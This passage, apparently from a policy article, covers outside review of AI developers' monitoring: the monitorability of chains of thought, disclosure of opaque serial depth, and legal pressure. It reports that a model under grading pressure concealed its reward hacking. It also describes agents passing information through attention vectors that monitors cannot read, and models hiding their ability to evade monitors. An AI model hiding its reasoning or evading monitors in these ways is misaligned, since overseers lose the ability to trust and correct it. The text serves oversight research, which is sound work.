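The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither. Examples found only in the internal version led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Chain-of-thought evidence also depends on how the model was trained. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic exposed chains of thought to grading pressure "quite a lot". In the small Gemini training run, such pressure led the model to leave more of its reward hacking unmentioned. A reviewer who sees only the finished text can't tell whether this has happened.

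In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra argues that it is too early to concentrate on verifying safety cases, because companies' claims are too imprecise to confirm or disprove and no company's public claims cover all the important questions about losing control of AI. Cotra, who works with METR, wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can judge the conclusions. Publication would also let competing developers test the same safety methods on their own models. For interpretability, this would mean publishing a probe's test results, its failures, and enough detail for another developer to repeat the method.

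### What outsiders don't know about frontier models

A reviewer has to know the model's design to use the table of tools. Logit attribution is exact only if the model adds its layers' outputs, and the token bottleneck exists only if no hidden state returns to an earlier layer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the full architectures of their strongest models, so outsiders can often prove what follows from a design without knowing whether a particular model has it.

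Redwood Research proposes a way to check some of these facts without revealing the rest. Companies would work with outside evaluators to report the opaque serial depth of their strongest models. Interviews with employees and a channel for whistleblowers could be enough, so the evaluators would not need to see the architecture. A company could state the depth as a multiple of an open-weight model's depth, with both calculated by the same published method. This would avoid the problem with OpenAI's statement about Astra, which used GPT-4 as its reference, a model whose architecture is unpublished.

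The reports would cover all general-purpose models at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including internal prototypes. Redwood wants prototypes included because a company can abandon a design more cheaply early in development. Its researchers also want companies to publish a policy on how they will weigh performance against monitorability, and to indicate how much they invest in architectures that could make monitoring harder.

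A reviewer cannot find every hidden channel from serial depth alone. If one agent gives another some of its stored attention vectors instead of a written message, the two can exchange information that no monitor can read, although the serial depth may barely increase. Redwood's researchers therefore ask companies to disclose whether agents communicate or store memories as such vectors. To use the other tools in the table, a reviewer would also need to know where the model normalizes, whether it mixes several residual streams and what has changed since the last model.

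Some tests work even when a model's architecture is secret. Redwood suggests measuring how well models perform without a chain of thought. If a new method improves this ability much more than overall performance, the model probably does more reasoning that it doesn't write out. In another test, a model tries to complete a harmful side task without alerting a monitor, first with a simple prompt, then with an optimized one, and then after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is included because a model might otherwise hide its ability to evade the monitor.

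Other proposals focus on the model's written reasoning. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes that developers give outsiders access to chains of thought and report four indicators: how natural the reasoning is, how faithful it is, how well monitors detect problems, and how much the reasoning helps them do so. In its audit, none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclosed all four. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, recommends in an issue brief that developers use monitorability scores when choosing architectures, and count the loss of readable reasoning as a serious disadvantage until interpretability offers comparable insight.

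Companies also face some legal pressure. Constantin reports that under the European Union's code of practice, companies evaluate monitorability and report it in a filing to the EU's AI Office. O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue in *Suspicious Minds* that companies must not make AI more capable at the expense of people's ability to scrutinize it. Amodei prefers light rules that require companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability before a release. He thinks it is too early to mandate the tests themselves.

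Giving evaluators access to evidence does not by itself make it public. In November 2026, METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic left the main conclusions about risk intact but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove information that could help competitors. Developers would probably object to publishing architectural details for the same reason. A verified answer to a narrow question, such as whether any hidden state bypasses the written tokens, would reveal much less to competitors than a full description of the model, and reviewers would learn from it whether the token bottleneck applies.
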